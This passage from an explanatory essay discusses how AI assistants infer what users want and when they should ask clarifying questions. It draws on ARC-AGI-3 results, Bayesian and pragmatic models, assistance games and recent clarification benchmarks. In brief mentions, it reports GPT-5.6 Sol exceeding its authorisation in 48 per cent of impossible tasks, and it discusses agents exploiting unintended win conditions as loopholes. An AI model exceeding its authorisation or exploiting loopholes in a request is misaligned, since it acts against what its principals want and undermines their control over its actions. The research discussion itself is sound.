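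Smaller systems did well too. Tufa Labs won a contest for programs that run offline on limited hardware, with a score of 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard using a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves, then write down which rules they have confirmed or ruled out.

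### What the harness contributes

OpenAI's experiment with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol helps to explain the gap in GPT-6 Astra's results on these games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

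Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability requires a model to succeed only under some test conditions. Letting the model remember its own reasoning seems a fair condition, since the human testers could remember theirs. Astra's 99.9 per cent result is therefore better evidence of what it can do than its 62.7 per cent result, which shows how much worse it does when it has to rely on its notes.

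The Foundation originally refused to use harnesses for official scores because a harness can contain part of the answer. It found that one hand-built harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game, which suggests that the harness's strategies happened to suit the first. That concern about harnesses applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which, as ARC Prize describes it, only manages memory and gives no hints about the games.

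The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize told OpenAI a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair. Mixing adapter and standard scores certainly misleads. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent compares an adapter score with a standard one. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase over GPT-5.6 Sol.

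The harness also affects what we can infer from a low score about a model's ability to find goals, because a model that finds the goal on the first level and loses track of it by the third will look much like one that never found it. In the Standard harness, Astra went from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 at the maximum. In the adapter it stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 over the same range, and TNW reports 96.7 with reasoning effort set to "none". Presumably much of the extra thinking in the Standard harness goes into recovering what the model had already worked out, perhaps including the goal.

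### Goal-finding inside a single score

Even if agents have perfect memory, the score can't isolate how well they find the goal. On the earlier level with a baseline of 20 actions, an agent that spends 20 moves on wrong ideas about how to win, realises its mistake and finishes in another 20 scores 0.25. So does an agent that sees the goal at once but takes a clumsy route of 40 moves.

Zeng and colleagues separate two things a player has to discover: a function $T$ that determines how the game changes after each action, and a test $G$ that returns 1 when the player has won. A player could know either one without knowing the other, and would still have to plan a route to a win after learning both.

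Their own harness, Schema, gives some idea of how much planning matters. It has the model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to search for a good sequence of moves. On the ten public games with the longest human baselines, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with the full harness and 59.2 per cent without the planning tools. On one LS20 level, the model without those tools began with a program that reproduced all 252 moves so far, but it still took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full harness. If the human baseline had been 65, the slower run would have scored about 0.08, mostly because of bad route-finding.

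A cleaner test would let the player investigate first and then measure what it had learned. One game in DiG-bench, a set of text games that Zeng and colleagues also used, comes close. The player asks whether strings of its choice satisfy a hidden rule, then has to classify new strings, losing a life for every wrong answer. This separates discovery from use quite well, although the player discovers a rule for sorting strings rather than what anyone wants. One could also run the ARC-AGI-3 games with the win condition stated and see how much the scores improve.

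### Win conditions and intentions

Like the original ARC, ARC-AGI-3 gives the knowledge view some support, because it credits players for working out a goal that nobody stated. But the player can check its guess, because the level ends when it does the right thing. After a wrong guess, it can usually undo the move or try something else, using only a few more actions. An assistant that handled the Portland request this way would book the Oregon flight, wait for the manager to complain, and then book the Maine one. The manager would pay for the wrong flight and might not discover the mistake until Thursday evening, at the wrong airport.

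The designers also help players discover the goal. They put an easy level first to show new players how the game works. If fewer than two of the ten testers finish a game, the designers watch recordings of the attempts and revise anything unclear. A busy manager sends a message without first testing whether people can work out what it asks for.

The score depends on the win condition as programmed, even though the designer who decided what winning should mean is arguably a kind of principal. In the Foundation's own example, an agent finds a two-action exploit in a level that takes humans 20 actions. The cap cuts the ratio from 10 to 1.15, but the exploit still scores about 1.32, more than the 1.0 for playing the level as well as the human baseline. The cap stops one extreme result from dominating the average, but it does not penalise the agent for winning in a way the designer never intended.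 Nobody is worse off for that win, but a principal whose assistant found the equivalent loophole in a request would have good reason to object.

The player also has no one to ask and can get more information only by making another move. Its score therefore cannot show whether it would have noticed that a request had two meanings, or judged that a question was worth interrupting someone to ask.

Understanding a request can also be easier than finding a win condition. "Book me a flight to Portland for Thursday" rules out almost everything an assistant might do, and a model that has read a lot about business travel can guess much of the rest. ARC-AGI-3 offers no such help. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize contrasted AI that can follow instructions with AI that can explore and adapt. The leading models of March 2026 seemed much better at following instructions. They scored below 1 per cent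 on the games, yet the Foundation credited models of that generation with commercially successful coding tools, whose users describe what they want in ordinary words. Poor memory in the official harness accounts for some of that contrast, so the comparison is only suggestive.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9 per cent separately from its claim of "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". One test it offers for that claim gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. This tests conduct, and a model could pass by being cautious, without any special insight into what the user wanted.

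## Inferring what someone wants from words, behaviour and context

Unlike an ARC-AGI-3 player, an assistant booking a flight usually can't test a guess about the goal by acting on it, so it has to weigh the evidence first. The standard method is Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory:

$$P(g \mid e) \propto P(g)\,P(e \mid g).$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal and $e$ is the evidence, which can include the principal's words, past behaviour and circumstances. The prior, $P(g)$, is the probability of the goal before considering the evidence. The likelihood, $P(e \mid g)$, is the probability of the evidence if the principal has that goal. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then scaling the results so they add up to 1, gives the posterior, $P(g \mid e)$.

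Suppose that 70 per cent of the manager's past trips to a Portland were to Oregon and 30 per cent to Maine, so the priors are 0.7 and 0.3. The calendar for Friday reads "Lunch with Dana". Dana is a customer who lives in Maine but travels a lot, so the entry is a weaker clue than a street address. The assistant reckons that an entry like this would appear in 60 per cent of the weeks when the manager flies to Maine and 20 per cent of the weeks when the manager flies to Oregon. Maine then gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, Oregon gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and

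$$P(\text{Maine} \mid \text{entry}) = \frac{0.18}{0.18+0.14} \approx 0.56.$$

The entry makes Maine only slightly more likely, and the assistant should give it a probability of 0.56 as the city the manager meant. An assistant that reasons perfectly and always books the likelier city will still be wrong in about 44 of every 100 cases like this one, so scoring a single booking can't show whether a mistake came from bad reasoning or bad luck. Whether the assistant should book at 0.56 also depends on how much trouble it would be to ask.

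More clues would help. The calendar entry moved the odds on Maine from 3:7 to 9:7. If the manager had also been looking up restaurants in Maine, and that too was three times as likely before a Maine trip, the odds would become 27:7, a probability of 0.79. This calculation only works if the clues are independent. If Dana's emailed invitation created the calendar entry automatically, the email adds nothing, and an assistant that counted both would be too confident.

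### A model of the person

The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 came from an assumption about how the manager behaves. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually do what serves their goals but sometimes slip, and that they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. In symbols,

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta V_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V_g(a')}},$$

where $V_g(a)$ is how well action $a$ serves goal $g$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better action. Say that one route is two steps longer than another and each step costs 1. A person with $\beta = 2$ takes the shorter route about 98 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is 73 per cent, and with $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random.

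An observer can put this formula into Bayes' rule and work backwards from actions to goals, which psychologists call inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people do something similar. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with a wall and three possible goals, A, B and C. Whenever the animation paused, the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some walls had a gap that gave a shortcut to B. When the dot went round the wall anyway, viewers thought A almost twice as likely as B, even if its latest steps pointed equally at both. Presumably they reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

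A model in which the dot is noisily rational and occasionally changes its goal predicted the ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.97. But a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96, because that move usually reveals the goal. The rule's large errors all came from mazes with a gap. In a second experiment, viewers saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. The difference was a little bigger there, with correlations of 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. So people do seem to take the whole path into account, at least in mazes, though they usually wouldn't need to.

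Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer goals by reversing the same mental process they use to plan. If they are right, a measure of intelligence that includes planning but leaves out goal inference splits a single ability in two, which is a good argument for the knowledge view. Inferring goals is harder than planning, however, because many goals can explain the same action, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge of what people are likely to want.

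AI researchers met this difficulty early. In reinforcement learning, a system learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the system observes behaviour that already earns the most reward and has to work out what the reward is. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because all behaviour then earns the same. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

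Many more plausible rewards also fit the manager's behaviour. The manager might travel to Oregon because they like it there, because there is an office there or because fares are cheap. An observer could often tell these explanations apart by waiting for circumstances to change, for example by seeing whether the manager still goes when fares double.

### What a speaker leaves unsaid

The manager also wrote a message, and people routinely infer more from a message than its words state. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) describes a driver who has run out of petrol and a passer-by who tells the driver that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open and has petrol to sell.

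Grice's explanation is that hearers assume speakers follow a "cooperative principle" and say what suits the purpose of the conversation. Under its more specific maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. If a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a possible intended meaning that would make it cooperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* applies the same account to requests phrased as questions. A manager who writes "Could you get me to Portland on Thursday?" wants the recipient to book a ticket as well as answer the question.

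According to Grice, the hearer draws on the usual meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, and assumes that both people have all this and know that they do. The last assumption matters in the Portland errand. Writing "Portland" is sensible if the assistant reserved a table for the manager in Maine an hour ago, but careless if the assistant only started this morning.

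The "rational speech act" model, which Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe, turns Grice's idea into a calculation. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who hears an utterance $u$ and rules out only the situations $w$ in which it is false. The speaker then tends to choose the utterance that would best inform this literal listener. The real listener uses Bayes' rule to work back from the speaker's choice:

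$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto P_{\text{lit}}(w \mid u)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_L(w \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w)\,P(w).$$

The number $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ did for actions. In Goodman and Frank's example there are three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. The speaker says "My friend has glasses" and could otherwise only have said "My friend has a hat". A literal listener would be undecided between the two faces with glasses. But a speaker whose friend wore both would do better to say "hat", which fits only one face. With $\alpha = 1$, that speaker says "glasses" a third of the time, while a speaker whose friend has only glasses always says it. The listener therefore gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4.

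In experiments with simple games like this, people divided 100 dollars in bets among the possible meanings, and their average bets closely matched the model's predictions. They did worse when the right answer required further layers of "she thinks that I think", and in several experiments they did no better than chance.

The same reasoning changes the Portland calculation, which so far has ignored the word "Portland" because it fits both cities. A careful manager could have written "Portland, Maine", and would have had more reason to add the state when going to the less usual place. The bare word is therefore slight evidence for Oregon, unless the manager expects the assistant to have seen the calendar. With $\alpha = 1$ and no extra cost for a longer message, the results are:

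| What the manager had in mind | Probability of Maine |
|---|---|
| Forgot that there are two Portlands | 0.56 |
| Wrote carefully, for an assistant who knows only the past trips | 0.42 |
| Wrote carefully, for an assistant who has also read the calendar | 0.60 |

An assistant who knows only the past trips would take "Portland" to mean Maine with probability 0.3. A careful manager therefore leaves out the state with probability 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, when going to Maine, and 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, when going to Oregon. Multiplying the earlier 0.18 and 0.14 by these figures gives about 0.042 for Maine and 0.058 for Oregon, so Maine's share of the total is 0.42.

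The better guess changes from Maine to Oregon and back, although the message and the calendar stay the same. The assistant needs to know how carefully the manager writes, and it can't learn that from the model. Goodman and Frank stress that the model describes what listeners assume about speakers. Real speakers are often self-centred and make mistakes.

### Separating goals from mistakes

The assistant can't learn both what the manager wants and what mistakes the manager makes from behaviour alone, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. The person's behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$,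 and for every possible $R$ there is some $p$ that produces the same $\pi$.

Three explanations fit every flight the manager has taken and predict the same flights in future. The manager may want to visit Oregon and plan sensibly, may want to avoid Oregon and pick the worst available option every time, or may want nothing in particular and take these same flights whatever the goal. A change in fares can show whether the manager likes Oregon or likes bargains, but it can't distinguish between these three explanations.

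Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the manager who always fails to avoid Oregon. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (program length), as Legg and Hutter did, and by that measure the perverse manager is hardly more complicated. The only changes needed are a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner, so that the person seeks the opposite of what they want. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

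The explanation that the manager wants nothing is about as simple as any explanation can be. We can build it by taking the shortest program that describes a planner and reward producing the manager's behaviour, running it to get that behaviour, and adding an instruction to behave that way whatever the reward is. Running the program and adding the instruction take very little code, so this explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest one. This holds for any programming language in which such steps are short, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable language.

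They also conjecture, with qualitative support, that an explanation people would accept is much longer than this. It would have to record, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. But the example of the perverse manager is enough to show the problem without this conjecture, since a rule that can't tell a goal from its exact opposite is no help to an assistant.

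Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He makes the problem as easy as possible by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants remains wide open even then. The table would include the person's answer to every question anyone could ask, so even unlimited questioning would not be enough in principle.

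Christiano is mainly concerned with systems that should do better than the people they learn from. A model that predicts people perfectly can imitate them, including their mistakes. To improve on them, the system has to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and more accurate prediction does not help with this. He doubts that a model of human error would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

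He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Booking a flight is much closer to driving. The Armstrong-Mindermann result is therefore a serious obstacle to inferring the manager's interest, or what the manager would want with full information, but a much smaller obstacle to inferring which city the manager meant, which the manager can confirm.

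### Is this knowledge specific to humans?

People infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. This supports one of the better arguments for excluding goal inference from measures of general intelligence. A brilliant alien would lack these assumptions. It might prove theorems and design engines, yet book the manager on a 4 a.m. flight to save $30. Its low score for goal inference would reflect its difference from us rather than a lack of intelligence, and the humans in the comparison group would get credit for assumptions they share with the manager.

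Some of the necessary assumptions are less specific to humans than they seem. Baker and colleagues told viewers that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, and the viewers inferred goals without difficulty. They assumed that an agent takes an efficient route to its goal, which is true of any competent planner. The task was easy partly because the aliens' possible goals were marked on the map. Grice hoped to show that his maxims are reasonable for anyone who wants to exchange information, and are more than a habit people pick up in childhood, but he wasn't sure that he could. If he was right, a clever alien could work out the maxims for itself, though it would still have to learn facts about people, such as when they go to bed.

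The stronger reply to the exclusion view is that learning about unfamiliar things from evidence is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, and this includes learning about human beings. A biologist can find out what bees prefer without being a bee. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the assumptions do not come from observation seems to rule this out, but their theorem concerns the true goal behind someone's behaviour. A test of goal inference can require less, such as predicting which ticket the manager will call the right one. The manager's answer is itself behaviour, so a system can learn to predict it from examples. The tester also assumes that the answer reveals what the manager wanted, but the system doesn't have to discover this. Christiano, despite his pessimism, expects ordinary progress in AI to lead to fairly good predictions of what people do.

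This reply works only if the system has had a chance to learn. An alien given one message and one calendar would fail through ignorance, so its low score would be little evidence about its intelligence. Chollet's measure scores how efficiently a system learns, so it would not penalise the alien for that ignorance. A tester could also invent a society with strange customs, describe the customs to every test-taker, and then ask what a member of that society meant. That would remove most of the advantage of being human, or of having read a great deal about humans.

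### How well language models do it

Language models aren't human and learned what they know about people from evidence, so their success would support the reply. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and an alien might have much less.

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a task much like the one with the faces. A speaker describes one of three grids of coloured squares, and the listener has to pick it out. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, was right 91 per cent of the time. Human listeners had scored 92 per cent, but they could talk back to the speaker and played 60 rounds with the same partner, while the model saw only the speaker's first description. Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, scored 77 and 53 per cent.

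Ali and colleagues also asked the models each question five times and checked how often the answers agreed. The smaller Qwen model gave its most common answer 88 per cent of the time, but that answer was right only 53 per cent of the time. A system like that would often be nearly certain when the evidence justified a confidence of about 0.56. Even GPT-5-mini, at 99 per cent, was more consistent than its accuracy warranted.

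Evidence about theory of mind is harder to interpret. Many tests are based on a children's story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Models have been trained on many versions of this story and may recognise the pattern without working out what Sally believes. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a position paper that calls the existing tests "broken" for language models. It also describes an evaluation of 22 models, including GPT-5.1, in which results varied widely and some kinds of question remained difficult.

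Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tried to avoid the problem with a new game. Two models each receive a profession and the same four words, and have to choose the same word without communicating. If one is a surgeon and the other a cook, the words might be "scalpel", "saucepan", "knife" and "house". When both know the other's profession, they should choose "knife". If only the surgeon knows, both should choose "saucepan", because the cook has no reason to think of surgery. When neither knows, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either job. The instructions tell both players who knows what.

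Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the sensible choice nearly every time when one or both players knew. When only one knew, most of the other 13 models did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games, usually because that player did not account for how little information the other had. When neither knew, even Gemini struggled unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the weaker models were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and developers have since released stronger models than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Players got no credit for agreeing on a different word, so the figures understate how often the models coordinated.

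The mistake these weaker models made would also cause them trouble with the Portland errand. Whether the careful manager's "Portland", with no state named, means the one in Oregon or the one in Maine depends on what the manager thinks the assistant has read, and an assistant that loses track of who knows what can't work that out.

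## Deciding whether to ask

An assistant that gives Maine a probability of 0.56 can book a flight there or interrupt the manager to ask. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong ticket would do and how much the manager minds the interruption.

### What a question is worth

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, $L$ the loss from being wrong, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the answer is sure to settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

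$$(1-p)\,L > c .$$

Suppose a right booking is worth 100 to the manager and a wrong one costs 200. A wrong booking therefore leaves the manager 300 worse off than a right one. The probability of Maine was 0.5625 before rounding, so asking is worth up to 0.4375 × 300, or about 131. If the calendar had shown the customer's street address and raised the probability to 0.98, asking would be worth at most 6.

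Asking too often is therefore also an error. Suppose each interruption is a loss of 10 to the manager, and the assistant handles a hundred requests at a confidence of 0.98. If it always asks, the total loss is 1,000. If it never asks, it gets about two bookings wrong, for a loss of 600. The manager is better off with the assistant that never asks, although a test that counted only correct bookings would give that assistant the lower score.

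The value of asking depends on the stakes as much as on the doubt. If the airline refunds most of the fare, so that a wrong booking costs 20 instead of 200, asking is worth about 52 when a guess has a 0.56 chance of being right. The figure of 131 also assumes that the assistant has to book something. When a wrong booking costs 200, the same guess is worth −31 on average, so an assistant that can leave the errand undone at no cost should do that rather than guess. Asking is then worth 100.

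The answer also has to arrive in time and change what the assistant does. If there is only a 50% chance that the manager will reply before the fare expires, the question is worth half as much. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but would not help the agent choose. Asking whether the user has to arrive by a certain time could settle the choice.

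An overconfident assistant will undervalue its questions. The smaller Qwen model that Ali and colleagues tested had a consistency of 0.88 but an accuracy of only 0.53. If it used its consistency as its confidence, it would value a question about the manager's flight at 36 instead of 141.

### When the agent's goal is the principal's goal

Russell's idea of a machine that starts out uncertain about people's objectives has an exact form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game for two players, a human and a robot, that researchers now often call an assistance game. At the start, chance picks a state of the world and a number $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of $\theta$ was, but only the human sees which one came up. At every step both players observe the state, choose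 their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two actions. The robot's objective never changes. It always tries to get the human as much reward as possible, and gets better at it as it learns about $\theta$. If the human wants coffee, the robot should fetch coffee, not start wanting it.

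The robot has a reason to learn about $\theta$ even without learning as a separate goal. In one of the paper's examples, the human wants paperclips and staples, and $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, making 50 of each is worth 50 on average, and each of the other options is worth 45. If the robot can first ask which item the human prefers, it can make 90 of that item, worth 67.5 on average, so asking raises the expected value by 17.5.

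A further question about how strongly the human prefers paperclips would add less than 0.3, because it would change the robot's choice only if the human was nearly indifferent. After the first answer, $\theta$ could still be anything from 0.5 to 1, but most of those values call for the same action. The robot can stop asking once the likely answers would hardly improve what it does. It has to stop when the human is no longer available, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it should then choose the action with the highest average reward over the remaining possibilities.

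The human has a reason to be clear, too. Before the robot acts, the human can make two items while the robot watches. With $\theta = 0.52$, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each item is worth 1. If the robot sees two paperclips, it will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If it sees one of each, it will infer that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. A manager who takes a second to type "Maine" likewise gives up a little to get a better result.

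In an assistance game, asking well helps the robot achieve its own objective, so even the exclusion view would have to credit it. This holds only if the designer gave the robot that objective. An assistant whose main objective was low fares could be just as good at judging questions and have no reason to ask this one. The game also assumes that the human knows $\theta$, but the naval staff in Simon's example could not say how much armour they wanted until they saw what it cost.

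### Noticing that something is missing

A robot in an assistance game knows every possible value of $\theta$, but an assistant reading an email has to notice that there is something to ask about. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several steps of web searching to answer. They started from questions with one definite answer and changed some of the details, so that several films, people or editions fitted the same description, or so that a stated fact was wrong. This produced 463 ambiguities. At each step the agent can search, ask or answer. If it asks about an ambiguity, a language model playing the user supplies a clue prepared in advance.

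The best of the 11 models answered 43.1 per cent of the questions correctly. Five of the models scored 27 to 40 points higher when Tao and colleagues gave them versions without the ambiguities. Tao and colleagues also calculated a detection score, which combines the share of ambiguities a model asked about with the share of its questions that were necessary. Noticing an ambiguity and asking about it well are clearly different skills. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max had a detection score of only 16.0 per cent and asked about one question for every 14 tasks, but 94.7 per cent of its questions were accurate. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, but only 61 per cent of its questions got it to the next step, compared with 90 per cent for Qwen.

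Across nine models, agents that searched and then asked got past an ambiguous step 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for agents that guessed straight away and 51.9 per cent for agents that kept searching before they guessed. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask and the simulator's clue always resolved the ambiguity. The result for repeated searching is still informative. Tao and colleagues suspect that many of these agents knew they had found several candidates but kept searching when only the user could choose between them.

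If so, "detection" is not quite the right name for the score, since an agent that notices an ambiguity but doesn't ask about it gets the same mark as one that never noticed. One remedy is to ask the agent about its doubts directly. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report two numbers at each step, their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. An agent unsure which shirt to pick should take care if the shop sells many similar ones, but should ask if nobody mentioned a size. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks and made the agent ask whenever its uncertainty about the request passed a threshold. Averaged over five models, the score for asking in the right cases was 73 per cent higher on the household-task benchmark than with a single confidence number. Matsnev changed only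 the prompt and the rule for acting on the numbers, so the models must already have been able to tell, to some extent, which requests were incomplete.

Tao and colleagues found that models detected false facts more easily than descriptions that fit several things. A false fact contradicts the search results, but if an assistant books a flight to the wrong Portland, the airline still confirms the booking and nothing signals a mistake.

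### Questions that someone can answer

Once an agent has noticed a gap, it needs a question that the user can answer and whose answer it can use. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with reports of software faults. They removed information from real reports, then had one model ask questions and another answer them from the original report. A separate coding agent then tried to fix the fault. Because this agent was the same throughout and did not ask the questions itself, differences in the results came from the questions.

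On 250 faults, the coding agent succeeded 22.4 per cent of the time with no questions and 41.6 per cent with the full report:

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI is a small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained for the purpose. It was about as useful as GPT-5, leading by only three faults out of 250, but it asked 41 per cent fewer questions. Of its questions, 26 per cent were about the error itself, such as requests for the error message, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's. In an earlier experiment, that kind of information was the most strongly associated with success, although the sample was too small to rank the kinds of information firmly.

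The training also rewarded questions that a user could answer. Someone who reports a fault can usually share the error message but is unlikely to know in what order the program's internal components run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out this reward, success fell to 24.4 per cent, barely better than asking nothing. Even the fully trained CLARITI had plenty of room to improve, since only 37 per cent of its questions asked for something that was missing from the shortened report and present in the original. (The user might have known more than the original report contained, so the true figure could be higher.)

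CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, learned to ask questions as useful as GPT-5's in one kind of work. This counts somewhat against treating good questions as a sign of general intelligence, because developers can train a model specifically to ask them, much as Chollet says developers can "buy" skill. But CLARITI did worse than GPT-5 when it needed a deep understanding of the code to notice that information was missing, and noticing such gaps looks like a more general ability.

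### Asking before it is too late

A good question loses its value if the assistant has already paid for the ticket. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with an upper limit on the value of an answer at time $t$,

$$\mathrm{VOI}(t) \le \mathrm{VOI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{VOI}(0)$ is its value at the start and $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If half of what the assistant has done rests on its guess about the city, a question that was worth 131 at the start is now worth at most about 66. Asking at the very first moment can be wasteful too, since the answer may be in a calendar that the assistant has not opened yet.

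To measure the effect of timing alone, Gulati and colleagues took away the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing information themselves, after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the usual number of actions. They used 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with software tools, the results were:

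| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues' results on MCP-Atlas support their conclusion that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work, but those results rest on only 18 pairs of task and model. On their programming tasks, late information was still useful because a programmer can rewrite code. Agents that learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through the work solved 71 per cent of the tasks, compared with 46 per cent for agents that never learned it. On a third benchmark, of office work, agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions, and timing made no clear difference.

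In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each, and let them ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through, respectively. Every task had something missing, so asking in 52 per cent of sessions is not in itself excessive, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 per cent of sessions and Claude in 11 per cent. They suggest that Claude may have asked better questions, but they also found GPT-5.2's questions specific and Claude's broader, which points the other way. With so few successes, the difference in success rates may have little to do with asking.

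### What the history shows and what only the user knows

A manager whose travel history already shows a strong preference for aisle seats will not want to be asked about seats. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can distinguish questions that a user's history answers from those that only the user can answer. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, belonging to an invented user called Jordan Avery, and can read a log of 3,051 things Avery has done. The log reveals some of the details that the 130 tasks leave out, and only Avery knows the others. If the request is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant Avery means, but only Avery knows the time and the number of guests. Ning and colleagues chose many of the hidden answers to differ from the app's default settings, so that an agent would seldom succeed by accepting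 the defaults.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6 per cent of the required operations but got everything right in 47.7 per cent of tasks. It asked for about 44 per cent of the details that only the user knew, and the other six models asked for fewer. Between 60 and 77 per cent of the agents' requests were necessary, and the rest were for information that was irrelevant, already in the log, or already requested.

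Ning and colleagues then told two models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. The share of details known only to the user that Claude Sonnet 5 requested rose from 26 to 85 per cent, and its success rate rose from 39.2 to 53.8 per cent. However, the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60 to 42.5 per cent. Ning and colleagues present this as a trade-off, which the rule for asking can help to weigh. Sonnet sent 113 more messages per hundred tasks and completed about 15 more of them, which is roughly eight extra messages for each additional task completed. Most people would accept that many messages when booking a flight, but perhaps not when ordering a pizza.

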